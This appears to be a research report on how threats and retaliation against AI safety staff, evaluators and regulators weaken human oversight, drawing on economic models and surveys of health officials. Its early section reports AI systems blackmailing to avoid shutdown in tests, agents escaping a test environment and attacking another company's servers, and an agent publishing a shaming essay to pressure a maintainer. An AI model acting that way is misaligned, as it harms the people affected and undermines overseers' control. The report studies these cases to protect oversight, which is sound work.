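# Intimidation and retaliation as a threat to human oversight of advanced AI

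## Who oversees advanced AI and how they can be pressured

Human oversight of advanced AI means finding out whether an AI system is safe and acting on the answer. People test a model before release, watch how it behaves in use, investigate accidents, and write and enforce rules. An overseer is anyone whose work is to check, report on or regulate the safety of an AI system, inside or outside the company that builds it.

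Good tests are of little use if the people who run them are afraid to report the results. Strangers can threaten overseers, employers can punish them, and governments can put them under political pressure. Most of the evidence on how much damage such pressure does, and on which protections reduce it, comes from fields other than AI, where it has a longer history. American health officials faced threats during the COVID-19 pandemic, as did election officials after the 2020 presidential election. Workers in nuclear power, aviation and finance have lost their jobs after raising safety or legal concerns.

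### Three groups of overseers

Safety staff inside AI companies see more of advanced AI than other overseers do, and they see it earlier. They look for dangerous abilities in new models, build the systems that monitor AI as it works and draft the company's safety reports. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months in advance. During those weeks, employees and any outsiders the company has let in are the only people who can object while there is still time to change or stop a release. When employees leave, the company loses people who know how the system was built and where its weak points are. If the people with access keep quiet about a problem, nobody else knows to ask about it.

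Outside evaluators are organisations or researchers who test a developer's systems or investigate its incidents but are not employed by it. After OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a testing ground in July 2026 and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August. Without such a body, the public has only the developer's account of its own accident. Evaluators are vulnerable because they usually need the developer's permission to see anything.

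The remaining group is regulators and other public officials. Some enforce laws, and only they can compel a company to act against its wishes. Others test models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines frontier models for risks before release, and developers let it switch off some of their safety filters so that it can measure what a model can do. AISI is therefore exposed to some of the pressures on both evaluators and public authorities. Its *Incident Report* shows what the public gains when officials are free to speak. The report describes how AI agents under test in July 2026 took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it discloses AISI's own errors: the institute had left internet access open and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. An institute that feared for its budget or leadership might have withheld those details,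 and other testers would then have been slower to fix the same faults.

### Where the pressure comes from

Intimidation means threats, harassment or violence that are meant to change what an overseer does, or that have that effect. Retaliation is punishment for raising a concern or doing an oversight job, such as dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or loss of access. Plenty of unwelcome pressure is neither, including being voted out of office. In April 2026, a town of 12,000 people near St. Louis voted out every incumbent on its council after they had approved a data center. Fortune (2026) reported that vote alongside a shooting in the same month, in which someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilman who had voiced support for a data center, leaving a note that read "no data centers".

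Members of the public have also threatened people at AI companies. On April 15, 2026, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and told a guard that a top executive was "going to be killed". He left without violence or an arrest, but five days earlier someone had tried to firebomb the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman and the Indianapolis councilman are not overseers, and most of the serious incidents so far have been aimed at people who build AI or favour it. But safety staff work in the same offices as the people who build AI, and a stranger who is angry at an AI company may not know or care which employees work on safety. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that San Francisco police had responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

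Employers can apply pressure more quietly, since they control pay, promotion and access to the systems that need checking. Whether a punishment counts as retaliation depends on its motive, which is often disputed. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, the company cited violations of its policies on sensitive information, while one of the three said they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

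Governments can dismiss an official, cut an agency's budget, open an investigation or withdraw a security clearance. They can also pressure people who have left public service. For example, Christopher Krebs led the US cybersecurity agency during the 2020 election and publicly vouched for the security of the vote. In April 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that revoked Krebs's clearance and ordered a review of his conduct in office. It also ordered the suspension of clearances held by staff at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs then worked. He resigned from the company a week later.

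The newest source of pressure is AI systems themselves. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed a fictional employee to avoid being shut down, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on that test. The zero is less reassuring for models trained on scenarios resembling the test. The paper says Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 this way, and that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. The best-documented case outside the laboratory began in February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used plotting library matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent under a project rule that a human must take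 responsibility for each contribution. The agent researched him online and published an essay of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes the essay as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The attempt failed, and the agent later posted an apology. Its anonymous operator then came forward and denied having ordered or read the essay. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted on its own, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that a human wrote the piece while posing as an AI. In the July 2026 incident that AISI described, an agent pressed another software maintainer to approve malicious code, and the maintainer refused. Neither maintainer was an AI safety official, but both were doing an overseer's job when they reviewed an AI system's work and rejected it.

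### Leaving and keeping quiet

Pressure can cause attrition, the loss of staff through resignation, early retirement or dismissal. It can also have a chilling effect, in which people who have not been punished themselves stay silent because they fear they would be. If a company fires an engineer for reporting a fault, the firing is retaliation and her departure is attrition. The chilling effect occurs when colleagues who saw the firing decide not to report the next fault.

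Attrition and silence among AI staff can move in opposite directions, though people often treat them as one problem. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about its risks, according to Fortune (2026). In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". The company's head of alignment science, who has kept his job, responded by agreeing that AI could kill humanity, Axios reported. Hinton and Coxon count as attrition, but the public heard more from them after they left. Turnover figures don't include employees who stay and say nothing.

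A frightened reviewer's silence can do as much harm as her resignation, because other people go on relying on her. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one new model in five has a serious flaw and that a reviewer finds 80% of these flaws. If she reports everything she finds, a model that passes her review has about a 5% chance of being flawed. (Of every 100 models, 80 are sound and she misses the flaw in 4, so 4 of the 84 models that pass are flawed.) If fear makes her hold back half of what she finds, the chance rises to 13%. If she holds back everything, it is 20%, the same as with no review. Her managers don't know that she is afraid, so they still believe it is 5%. If she had resigned, they would at least have known that the model was unchecked, and they could have delayed the release or found another reviewer.

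Staying silent may sometimes do less harm than resigning. Someone who stays can fix small problems quietly, train new colleagues and perhaps speak up later, when the danger is greater or the boss has changed. A resignation may permanently remove years of experience. Which does more harm depends on how easily the employer can replace the person and how much others rely on that person's word.

Silence is harder to measure than resignation because employers keep records of who resigned and when, but nobody records the memo an employee decided not to write. A fall in safety complaints could mean that a company has become safer or that its staff have become more frightened. Researchers can ask people whether they have held back concerns, but the most frightened may be the least likely to answer.

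### How many would have left anyway?

Attrition is easier to count, but some people who leave after a wave of threats would have left anyway because they retired, moved with a spouse, burned out or got a better offer. To work out how many departures the threats caused, a study has to estimate how many people would have left without them and subtract that number from the total.

If 30 of an agency's 200 inspectors quit in the year after a campaign of harassment, and 18 leave in an ordinary year, the harassment accounts for about 12 departures, even if all 30 mention it when they leave. This estimate assumes that nothing else changed. For health officials in 2020, much else did, since the pandemic that brought the threats also brought exhausting hours and bitter political fights. Researchers can try to address this problem by comparing places where officials received threats with places where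 they did not. However, threats tend to follow local conflict, which can drive people out of a job even when no one threatens them.

Counting departures from AI companies would be a misleading way to measure intimidation. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned within a single week in February 2026 and warned of the technology's risks. Resigning in protest at a company's direction is different from being driven out, so it would be wrong to count these resignations as intimidation without further evidence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its founders, left in May 2024 during arguments about how much priority safety should have, six months after Altman's brief removal and return, according to Fortune. The disagreement, the soured relations and the appeal of a new project might each have been enough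 to make him leave.

The same problem applies to silence, though it gets less attention there. Some people say nothing because they have found nothing, while others have found something but assume that reporting it would change nothing. Protection from punishment would do little for the second group.

### Why compare AI with health, elections and regulated industries

AI companies have too few overseers and too short a history to provide reliable statistics on how pressure affects those overseers. The United States, by contrast, has thousands of local health and election officials who do much the same job in different places. Some are threatened and others are not, and surveys of both professions report widespread harassment. In nuclear power, aviation and finance, laws have for decades forbidden employers to punish people for making certain reports, so there are complaints, rulings and settlements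 from which to judge whether the protection worked.

The comparison with public health officials is imperfect, and some of the differences make AI researchers easier to pressure while others make them harder to pressure. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a specialist in testing them who gets a reputation as a troublemaker has few other places to do the same work. That is a reason to keep quiet. But those companies also compete hard for talent, and a researcher in demand can move to a rival quickly. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 with public criticism of the company's priorities and joined Anthropic the same month. A turnover study of OpenAI would record him as a loss even though he went on doing safety research, whereas a county health director who gives up and retires is a loss to the whole field.

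AI companies pay employees partly in equity that vests over several years. Anyone who resigns or is dismissed before it has all vested usually forfeits the rest, which at a fast-growing company can be worth far more than a salary. Public pensions give people a similar reason to stay in their jobs, but the sums are much smaller. Other things being equal, large unvested holdings should lead to fewer resignations and more silence than the health and election figures suggest.

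Secrecy is probably the most important difference. An election official can often use public records to show that a count was sound. An AI employee's evidence is in confidential code, internal messages and unreleased models, and showing it to outsiders may break a contract even when the concern is justified. An employer that wants to punish a critic therefore has a plausible rule to cite, and one that is responding to a real leak will look as if it is retaliating. Nuclear power is the closer comparison here because its workers also handle information that they may not publish. The health and election evidence is a better guide to threats from strangers, where trade secrets matter less. None of these fields has a precedent for threats that come from the system under inspection.

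## What economic models predict when overseers can be threatened

Economists have built formal models of intimidation, mostly about politicians, drug cartels and dishonest managers. They start with assumptions about what people want, then work out who would give in to a threat, who would avoid the job and who would keep quiet. These models can't show how common threats are, and both their predictions and the protections they suggest depend heavily on the assumptions.

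### Honest officials who give in

*Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models a policymaker who wants to be re-elected. The best policy depends on circumstances that change at random. If nobody can harass her, she always chooses the best policy because she wants to be re-elected. If an interest group can harass her, she chooses it only in some circumstances, even though she is honest and able.

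A simplified version shows why. Let v be the value to the official of keeping her job, q the amount by which choosing the good policy raises her chance of keeping it, and h the harm the group will do to her if she chooses that policy. The value of q is large when voters can easily see that she was right and small when the matter is obscure. She chooses the good policy only if q × v is at least h. If v is 10 and h is 3, she chooses it when q is at least 0.3 and gives in when q is lower. With no group, h is zero and she always chooses the good policy.

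By this reasoning, threats do the most damage where the public is least able to judge a decision. This applies to much of AI oversight, since outsiders usually can't see the evidence for holding a model back. The damage is also hard to detect afterwards, because a group whose threat works never has to carry it out. The official makes a poor decision, but there is no harassment or resignation on record.

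Dal Bó and Di Tella conclude that the public should make harassment more expensive for the group and office more rewarding. In the example, raising v from 10 to 15 makes the official hold firm whenever q is at least 0.2. They add that voters may be wise to ignore bad press about a politician's private life, which would make smear campaigns somewhat less effective.

Whether it helps to make the job more rewarding depends on who controls the job. Voters, rather than the group threatening a politician, decide whether she keeps her job. But a safety researcher at an AI company may face a threat from her own employer. If the threat is dismissal, a raise or a large grant of unvested equity gives her more to lose, which increases h and makes her easier to silence.

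In the simplified model, the official also has no conscience. An official who put some value on doing the right thing would resist larger threats, but a large enough threat would still sway her.

### Able people who never apply

*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) adds bribes by the group and the decision to enter public life, both of which *Capture by Threat* leaves out. The title is Spanish for "silver or lead?", the choice between a bribe and a bullet that Colombian drug cartels gave judges and other officials. The threat in the model can also be a lawsuit or a smear campaign.

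A group wants a favour from an official who earns a wage w. Granting it would leave her worse off by c, which covers guilt, the trouble of keeping it secret and the risk of getting caught. The group offers a bribe b and threatens a punishment p. She ends up with w + b − c if she agrees and w − p if she refuses, so she agrees if b is at least c − p. The group has no reason to pay more than that, so each extra dollar's worth of threatened punishment reduces the bribe by a dollar.

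Substituting b = c − p into the official's payoff gives w + (c − p) − c = w − p. She is worse off by p whether she agrees or refuses. If the group could only bribe, it would have to pay the full c, and she would end up with w either way.

Suppose a public job pays $100,000 and granting the favour would be as bad for the official as losing $40,000. If the group can make a threat as bad as losing $20,000, a bribe of only $20,000 is enough. An official who agrees ends up with the equivalent of $80,000 ($100,000 + $20,000 − $40,000), and so does one who refuses ($100,000 − $20,000). People who foresee this when considering the job will compare what they could earn elsewhere with $80,000 rather than $100,000.

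| Candidate | Outside pay | Applies without threats (job worth $100,000) | Applies with threats (job worth $80,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60,000 | Yes | Yes |
| B | $75,000 | Yes | Yes |
| C | $90,000 | Yes | No |
| D | $98,000 | Yes | No |
| E | $120,000 | No | No |

The model assumes that outside pay measures ability and that the government hires the ablest applicant. The government hires D if there are no threats and B if there are. E would not apply even without threats. To attract D despite the threats, the government would have to offer a salary of $118,000. Dal Bó and colleagues point out that when the threats are violent, the necessary raises may be so large that curbing the threats is cheaper.

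The group has to carry out a threat only against officials who refuse. In the model, threats therefore become harsher as more officials give in, because the group rarely has to pay to carry them out. An official who refuses makes intimidation more expensive, which gives her colleagues some protection. The model can also produce a vicious circle in which weak officials enforce the law badly, which makes threats cheaper, and cheaper threats keep able people out of office.

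In June 2002 the FARC, Colombia's main guerrilla group, demanded that 463 of the country's 1,098 mayors resign. Two months later it had killed two mayors, and 222 had resigned. This is strong evidence that credible death threats cause officials to resign, but weaker evidence for the model, which is about the ability of the people who fill the jobs. The resignations alone do not show whether the replacements were less able.

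Argentina offers a closer parallel to regulators who fear lawsuits. During the 2002 economic crisis, Mario Blejer, the central bank's president, asked for legal immunity for its leadership. Banks could easily take their regulators to court, and he was having trouble attracting distinguished professionals to the board. Congress refused and he resigned. Dal Bó and colleagues find that immunity shelters corrupt officials as well as honest ones. In their model, it reduces corruption where courts are bad at telling true accusations from false ones and increases it where courts are good at this.

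The model ignores the reasons other than pay that lead many people to take public jobs, but this matters less than it seems to, because committed people can also be close to quitting. If E valued public service at $30,000 a year, she would apply when the job was worth $100,000 and drop out when it was worth $80,000, because 100 + 30 is more than 120 and 80 + 30 is less.

The assumption that only public jobs attract threats matters more, because threats push people out of oversight only if the alternative job is safer. Strangers have also threatened staff at AI companies. If building AI becomes as dangerous as checking it, a government tester has less reason to leave for a developer.

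The model also gives the group all the bargaining power, which leaves honest and corruptible officials equally badly off. If officials could negotiate the bribe, corruptible ones would do better than honest ones, and the honest ones would leave first.

### Aiming retaliation at whoever reported

In both of these models the group threatens the decision-maker. But often the person with the power to act knows little and depends on someone else to speak up, as a board or a regulator depends on a company's engineers. Chassang and Padró i Miquel model that situation in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014), published in its final version as *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019).

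An authority investigates with probability σ₁ if a witness reports wrongdoing and with probability σ₀ if she does not. The wrongdoer can't see her report, but he can see whether investigators arrive. He threatens her with harm r if they arrive.

Under the obvious policy of investigating every report and nothing else, the probability of an investigation is 1 after a report (σ₁) and 0 without one (σ₀), so an investigation proves that the witness talked. The wrongdoer can then silence her by threatening severe retaliation, which he never has to carry out because she doesn't report.

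Now suppose that the authority investigates with probability σ₁ = 60% after a report and σ₀ = 20% without one. Chassang and Padró i Miquel give example payoffs that fit this case. An investigation of real wrongdoing is worth 4 to the witness if she reported it and 1 if she did not. She reports if σ₁(4 − r) is at least σ₀(1 − r), where r is the harm the wrongdoer does to her if the authority investigates. The wrongdoer gains 5 from his wrongdoing, loses 10 if the authority investigates, and loses another 20 for each unit of r.

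| | Rates of 1 and 0 | Rates of 0.6 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat needed to silence the witness | 4 | 5.5 |
| Expected harm that reporting adds, if the threat is 4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Wrongdoer's payoff if he silences her | 5 | −19 |
| Wrongdoer's payoff if he lets her report | −5 | −1 |
| Wrongdoer's payoff if he behaves | 0 | 0 |

Reporting now adds less to the witness's expected harm because silence no longer keeps her safe. With a threat of 4, she expects harm of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 if she reports and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 if she doesn't, so reporting adds only 1.6. The authority now ignores some reports, which makes reporting less worthwhile, but she is still better off on balance.

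The wrongdoer's incentives change more. Even if he silences her, investigators come 20% of the time, and he then has to carry out his threat at a large loss to himself. On average he loses 0.2 × 20 × 5.5 = 22 from retaliating and another 2 from the investigations, against a gain of 5, so his best choice is to behave.

This policy leads the authority to waste investigations. Suppose there are 100 sites, 10 of which have a hidden fault, and every witness reports truthfully. With an investigation rate of 1 after a report and 0 otherwise, the authority investigates only the 10 bad sites. With rates of 0.6 and 0.2, it investigates 6 of the bad sites, ignores true reports about the other 4, and investigates 18 sites where nothing is wrong. If the policy deters everyone from hiding faults, the authority will carry out 20 investigations and find nothing. Someone looking for savings would then be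 tempted to cancel the investigations, and people would start hiding faults again.

How much waste is necessary depends on how much the wrongdoer loses by retaliating. With the payoffs above, the cheapest effective policy investigates at a rate of 0.5 after a report and only about 0.05 without one. But those payoffs set the wrongdoer's loss high, at 20 per unit of harm to the witness. If it were less than about 2.7, investigation rates of 0.6 and 0.2 would no longer deter him. If he lost nothing, the authority would have to investigate at least half of all sites where nobody had complained. An employer who passes someone over for promotion loses very little and can deny the motive, so random investigations are probably a weaker defence against quiet retaliation than against violence or open dismissal.

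An authority might also find it hard to deliberately ignore a credible report. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest adding the noise when the report is recorded, a method called garbled reporting. Each witness privately picks one of two lotteries. The one for reporting wrongdoing records a complaint with probability 0.6, and the other does so with probability 0.2. The authority investigates every recorded complaint. No record proves what any witness chose, but subtracting 0.2 from the share of recorded complaints and dividing by 0.4 gives the overall reporting rate. If 28% of the records are complaints, 20% of witnesses reported wrongdoing. Researchers have since tried garbled reporting with factory workers.

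The example assumes that no witness wants to get an innocent person investigated and that investigations do innocent people no harm. Chassang and Padró i Miquel drop both assumptions in their general model and find that garbling can then backfire. It protects malicious witnesses as well as honest ones. And if investigations harm innocent people, more random investigations reduce the reward for behaving well, so wrongdoing can rise. This second problem applies to AI, because a random investigation that delays the release of a sound model harms its developer.

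They also show that a single complaint rate is compatible with any amount of wrongdoing, from none to universal. To learn more, an authority can raise both probabilities in proportion, for example from 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.2. Witnesses then have the same cover as before, so once everyone has adjusted, any change in reporting must come from a change in wrongdoing. If the share of witnesses reporting wrongdoing falls from 20% to 12%, wrongdoing has fallen by at least 8 percentage points.

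A British accounting case gives some support to the idea that random checks encourage reporting. Until 2004 the Financial Reporting Review Panel, which policed company accounts, investigated only when someone complained. It then began to review between 180 and 270 companies a year regardless of complaints. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year in 1999–2004 to 50 a year in 2005–2011. In the model, complaints would rise because a company's auditor could now complain without the investigation exposing him. Chassang and Padró i Miquel call this only an anecdote, since accounting standards across Europe were changing in the same years.

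Brazil provides a better test because the government chose which municipalities to audit by lottery. Muço (2019), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, found that after the government announced an audit, the likelihood of a complaint from that municipality rose to three or four times its earlier average. The rise was larger where the audits uncovered more corruption. The lottery makes it likely that the audits caused the increase, but Muço notes that people may have complained because they thought someone would finally listen. Anonymous complaints rose too. People who trusted the anonymity would not have needed extra protection, so either they did not trust it or the hope of being heard explains part of the increase.

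### When a second accuser does not help

*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) shows that when conviction carries a severe punishment, fear of retaliation can make even two accusations nearly worthless as evidence.

In one economic model, a manager has two opportunities to break the rules, and a different employee would witness each offence. The employees decide separately whether to accuse him. Anyone who accuses him suffers retaliation if he keeps his job, and some employees have grudges that might lead them to accuse him falsely. A judge, or equally a company's board, removes him if the probability that he committed at least one offence is above a threshold, say 90%.

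Suppose removal would be a disaster for the manager. If one accusation could get him removed, two would certainly do so, and he would never risk offending. But a judge who knew he never offended would not believe any accusation. In the only stable outcome, removing him takes two accusations, and even then he sometimes keeps his job.

The manager can therefore get away with one offence, so he commits at most one. The employee who sees it realises that her colleague probably saw nothing and won't back her up. This makes her more reluctant to report it, because she would face retaliation alone. An employee who saw nothing thinks it more likely that the colleague did see something, so if he has a grudge, he feels safer making a false accusation. As the punishment grows, a pair of accusations becomes almost as likely against an innocent manager as against a guilty one.

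Offences then become common. In the model, two accusations against a manager bring the judge exactly to the 90% threshold. If two accusations are 100 times as likely against a guilty manager as against an innocent one, only about 8% of managers must be offending for the judge to reach that threshold. If they are only 1.1 times as likely, about 89% must be offending.

With one possible offence and one witness, the result is the opposite. Severe punishment makes the accusation highly informative and offences rare. A small risk of retaliation helps because it discourages people with minor grudges. Pei and Strulovici also consider keeping reports secret unless both employees accuse. That removes the fear of being the only accuser, but it also lets people make false accusations without risk, so the reports still aren't highly informative.

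Their main remedy is to judge each charge separately, which removes the manager's reason to hold back after one offence and the witnesses' reason to worry about each other. This can produce verdicts that look absurd. Suppose the threshold for conviction is a 50% probability of guilt. A manager who is 99% likely to have committed exactly one of two offences, with a 49.5% chance for each, would go free, while a manager who is 51% likely to have committed a single offence would lose his job. A board would find it hard to keep the first manager. Another remedy is milder punishment, since a single accusation can then be enough to convict. An earlier version of the paper, *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019), also considers paying a reward to anyone who accuses alone. The reward offsets the retaliation, but it costs money and gives the manager and the employees a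 reason to collude.

The result depends on each witness seeing a different offence. If several engineers read the same alarming test result, each knows that the others saw it and could back her up. An AI company that splits its safety work into compartments, so that each person sees only one problem, comes much closer to the conditions in which accusations lose their value.

### Predictions that data could refute

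*Plata o Plomo?* predicts that when threats increase and pay does not, the best applicants will be less able than before. If records of who applied and what they could earn elsewhere showed that the quality of applicants had held steady, that would count against the model. Resignation figures can't settle the question because they don't include candidates like C and D, who never join.

*Capture by Threat* and the Chassang and Padró i Miquel model both allow for threats that lead staff to make more lenient decisions or stop reporting problems, even while turnover stays normal. If people who stay in threatened offices catch and report as many faults as people in similar unthreatened offices, that would be evidence against this effect. To make the comparison, researchers would need an independent count of the faults, for example from later accidents or repeat inspections.

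If garbled reporting works by protecting people, it should increase reports most among those with the most to fear. An equal increase among people who face no retaliation would suggest another cause. A sharper test is to raise both investigation rates in proportion. The model predicts no change in reports before wrongdoers adjust, because witnesses have as much cover as before. If reports rise immediately, people are responding to a higher chance that their reports will be investigated.

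Pei and Strulovici's model predicts that when a board pools separate accusations, harsher penalties will make them less reliable. It would be evidence against the model if later investigations confirmed just as large a share of accusations after penalties rose, provided each witness had seen a different offence.

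## What health and election officials report in surveys

The economic models take threats as given, but surveys can help show how common threats are and who receives them. The best-studied group is the American public health officials who closed businesses and required masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers also regularly survey the local officials who run elections.

### Harassment in the first year of the pandemic

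Ward, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials*, combined a survey of local health departments with a list of officials whose actual or possible departure had made the news. The National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO), which represents local departments, sent the survey to 2,430 of them between October 2020 and February 2021, and 583 (24%) answered.

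The survey asked departments about harassment that they or their officials had faced over COVID-19 since March 2020. One person answered for each department, choosing from ten forms of harassment and marking whether each was aimed at the department, its leaders or other staff. Some harassment was reported by 335 departments (57%), which made 1,499 reports, or about 4.5 each. A report records that a form of harassment occurred, not how many times, so one abusive email to a director would count the same as a thousand.

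| Form of harassment | Aimed at leaders (% of departments) | Aimed at anyone or at the department (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General backlash on social media | 33 | 51 |
| Hostile messages to an individual | 30 | 39 |
| Coordinated online demonstrations | 9 | 16 |
| Threats to personal or family safety | 9 | 15 |
| Demonstrations in public places | 6 | 10 |
| Publishing someone's personal information | 7 | 9 |
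| Demonstrations at homes or other private places | 2 | 2 |
| Any form | 43 | 57 |

In news accounts, one official in the Midwest, who resigned in November 2020, described strangers following the family to a park and photographing the children. Another, who was fired the same month after ten years in the job, said people had accosted his children at school and his wife at the grocery store. Many of those who resigned also complained that politicians had ignored their expertise, and some felt the public blamed them for rules they had no authority to make.

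Ordinary staff also reported harm. *Symptoms of Mental Health Conditions and Suicidal Ideation* found that among public health workers surveyed in March 2022, 53% of those who had received job-related threats had symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder.

### Why 57% and 36% cannot be combined

The news list contains 256 state and local officials, 222 of whom left their posts between March 2020 and January 2021. Of those who left, 120 resigned, 58 retired, 20 lost their jobs and 24 left in other ways. Ward and colleagues found reports that 80 of the 222 (36%) had been harassed.

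This 36% can't be combined with the 57% from the survey to work out how much harassment contributed to turnover, because the two figures describe different groups. The 57% is a share of departments that answered the survey, most of whose leaders were still in office, while the 36% is a share of departures found in news reports. Dividing 36% by 57% gives 0.63, but that is not the share of harassed officials who left.

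Measuring the effect of harassment requires comparing the share of harassed officials who left with the share of other officials who left. Suppose someone tries to estimate both shares from these figures. There are roughly 2,500 state and local health departments. Assume that each has one leader and that 57% of the leaders, or 1,425, worked in a department that faced harassment.

| | Harassment (1,425 leaders) | No harassment (1,075 leaders) |
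|---|---|---|
| Departures if news reports mentioned all the harassment | 80 (5.6%) | 142 (13.2%) |
| Departures if news reports missed it in half of the other 142 cases | 151 (10.6%) | 71 (6.6%) |

Under the first assumption, harassment seems to cut departures by more than half, which is hard to believe. Under the second, it seems to raise them by more than half. The estimate switches from a decrease to an increase if reporters missed harassment in at least 47 of the 142 cases, and nobody knows how many they missed.

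News reports probably missed much of the harassment that the survey recorded. A department could report hostile Facebook comments in the survey, but a reporter covering a retirement might never hear about them or might leave them out. *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States*, a study of newspaper reports from 2020 to 2023, counted 28 violent threats from the public and only 8 cases of harassment on social media, whereas in the survey social media backlash was far more common than threats. In one case the newspapers covered, a man asked a sheriff to provide weapons and a venue for a duel with a public health officer.

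The list is also a poor guide to officials who stayed, because those who stayed on quietly had no reason to be on it. Of the 34 listed people whose jobs were in doubt but who had not left, 32 (94%) had faced harassment, compared with 36% of those who left. This gap comes from how people got onto the list and isn't evidence that harassment keeps officials in their jobs. For the same reason, the fact that 20 of the 30 listed officials who received direct threats stayed shows that many people carry on after a threat, but can't be used to estimate what proportion do.

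Even an accurate count of departures "alongside" harassment would include some that would have happened anyway. Kris Ehresmann, one of the public faces of Minnesota's pandemic response, received daily hate mail and threats to her safety. She told CIDRAP News, for *Public health officials detail threats, changed landscape post-pandemic*, that the threats eventually pushed her to retire early in 2022, which she had already been considering. Harassment may have ended her career only a few years sooner.

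The NACCHO survey included a direct question about causes. Twenty-five departments, about 4% of those that answered, said that 32 leaders had resigned, been reassigned or been fired because of political pressure or conflict over the COVID-19 response. This is better evidence that people lost their jobs because of pressure, but it relies on the opinion of whoever filled in the form, who may have been the departed leader's successor. It also leaves out anyone who quit because of threats from strangers that had nothing to do with politicians.

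Later accounts have misread the 36%. Horney, Harjivan and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Threats to public health workers* that more than one in three local health directors had retired, resigned or been fired. CIDRAP News then reported that a third of public health leaders had gone "because of the threats". On Ward and colleagues' figures, 222 departures from about 2,500 departments would be 9% of leaders, and the 80 with reported harassment would be 3%.

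### Threats from the public and pressure from above

Horney and colleagues' own data come from a University of Delaware study with two surveys. In the autumn of 2020, 390 public health practitioners and academics, recruited through professional networks and social media groups, answered an online survey. A quarter of them (99) said that they or someone in their agency had received personal threats from outside the agency. In the summer of 2021, 85 of the 390, from 23 states, answered a second survey.

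UDaily's *Threats to public health workers*, the university's article about the study, wrongly presents the results as a near doubling of threats, from 25% to 41%. Both percentages come from answers people gave in 2020. The 25% is for all respondents, and the 41% is for the 85 who later came back. Among the 305 who did not, the figure was 21%.

People who reported threats in 2020 were about twice as likely as the other respondents to answer again. Of the 99 who reported threats, 35 answered again (35%), compared with 50 of the other 291 (17%). If the researchers had reached only the 85 who answered again, they would have overestimated the share reporting threats in 2020 by 16 percentage points.

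The written answers are more informative about how pressure can distort an official's work. Some respondents said their own leaders had asked them to alter data to make the situation look better or to support looser restrictions. Others said that elected officials pressed them for data that would back a different conclusion, or that outside leaders had threatened job cuts. In all, 32 of the 85 said that they or someone in their agency had received political threats. An official in Ward and colleagues' study described a state government threatening to withdraw funding for contact tracing and the rest of a department's COVID-19 response. The official called it "a tough balance" and resigned in August 2020.

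Dal Bó and Di Tella's model predicts that an honest official will sometimes give in in these situations. A survey that covers only harassment and departures will miss a health worker who alters a figure and keeps her job. The answers from 85 volunteers show that the requests were real, but can't show how often people complied. A safety evaluator whose employer wants a test result to look better faces much the same choice about whether to comply.

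### Harassment and plans to leave

The Public Health Workforce Interests and Needs Survey (PH WINS) is a survey of individual employees of state and local health departments. In 2021, 41% of executives and 16% of the whole workforce agreed with the statement "I have felt bullied, threatened, or harassed by individuals outside of the health department", according to the de Beaumont Foundation, which helps to run the survey. The 16% is consistent with NACCHO's 57%, which is a share of departments, because a department of 200 people counts as harassed even if only its director was a target.

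In *The Role of Harassment in the Mental Well-being*, McCall, Alford and colleagues (2022) found that local employees in the 2021 data who had experienced harassment were more likely to say they wanted to leave, and rated their mental health lower. NACCHO (2022) added that many of those who intended to resign planned to leave public health altogether.

The Canadian study *Understanding the mental health and intention to leave* surveyed 671 public health workers between November 2022 and January 2023, and a third of them intended to leave their positions within a year. Workers who felt bullied, threatened or harassed because of their work had 1.64 times the odds of intending to leave as those who did not, after adjustment for other characteristics of the workers and their workplaces. If 30% of the other workers intended to leave, about 41% of the harassed workers would intend to, with a plausible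 range of 33% to 50%.

Harassment may not explain all of that gap. People who are already unhappy at work may be more likely to remember an angry phone call or to describe it as harassment. Local conflict may also cause both the harassment and the wish to leave. The Canadian workers answered all the questions at the same time, so their answers can't show whether the harassment or the wish to leave came first.

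The trend over time is another reason for caution. Leider, Shah and colleagues compared the PH WINS results for 2017 and 2021 and found that the share of employees considering leaving had risen only from 28% to 30%. If harassment had been a major reason for wanting to leave across the whole workforce, that share should have risen more during the pandemic, when there was so much harassment. But only about one employee in six reported harassment, so even a strong effect on those people would have raised the overall share by just a few points. Some of the people most affected had also left before the 2021 survey.

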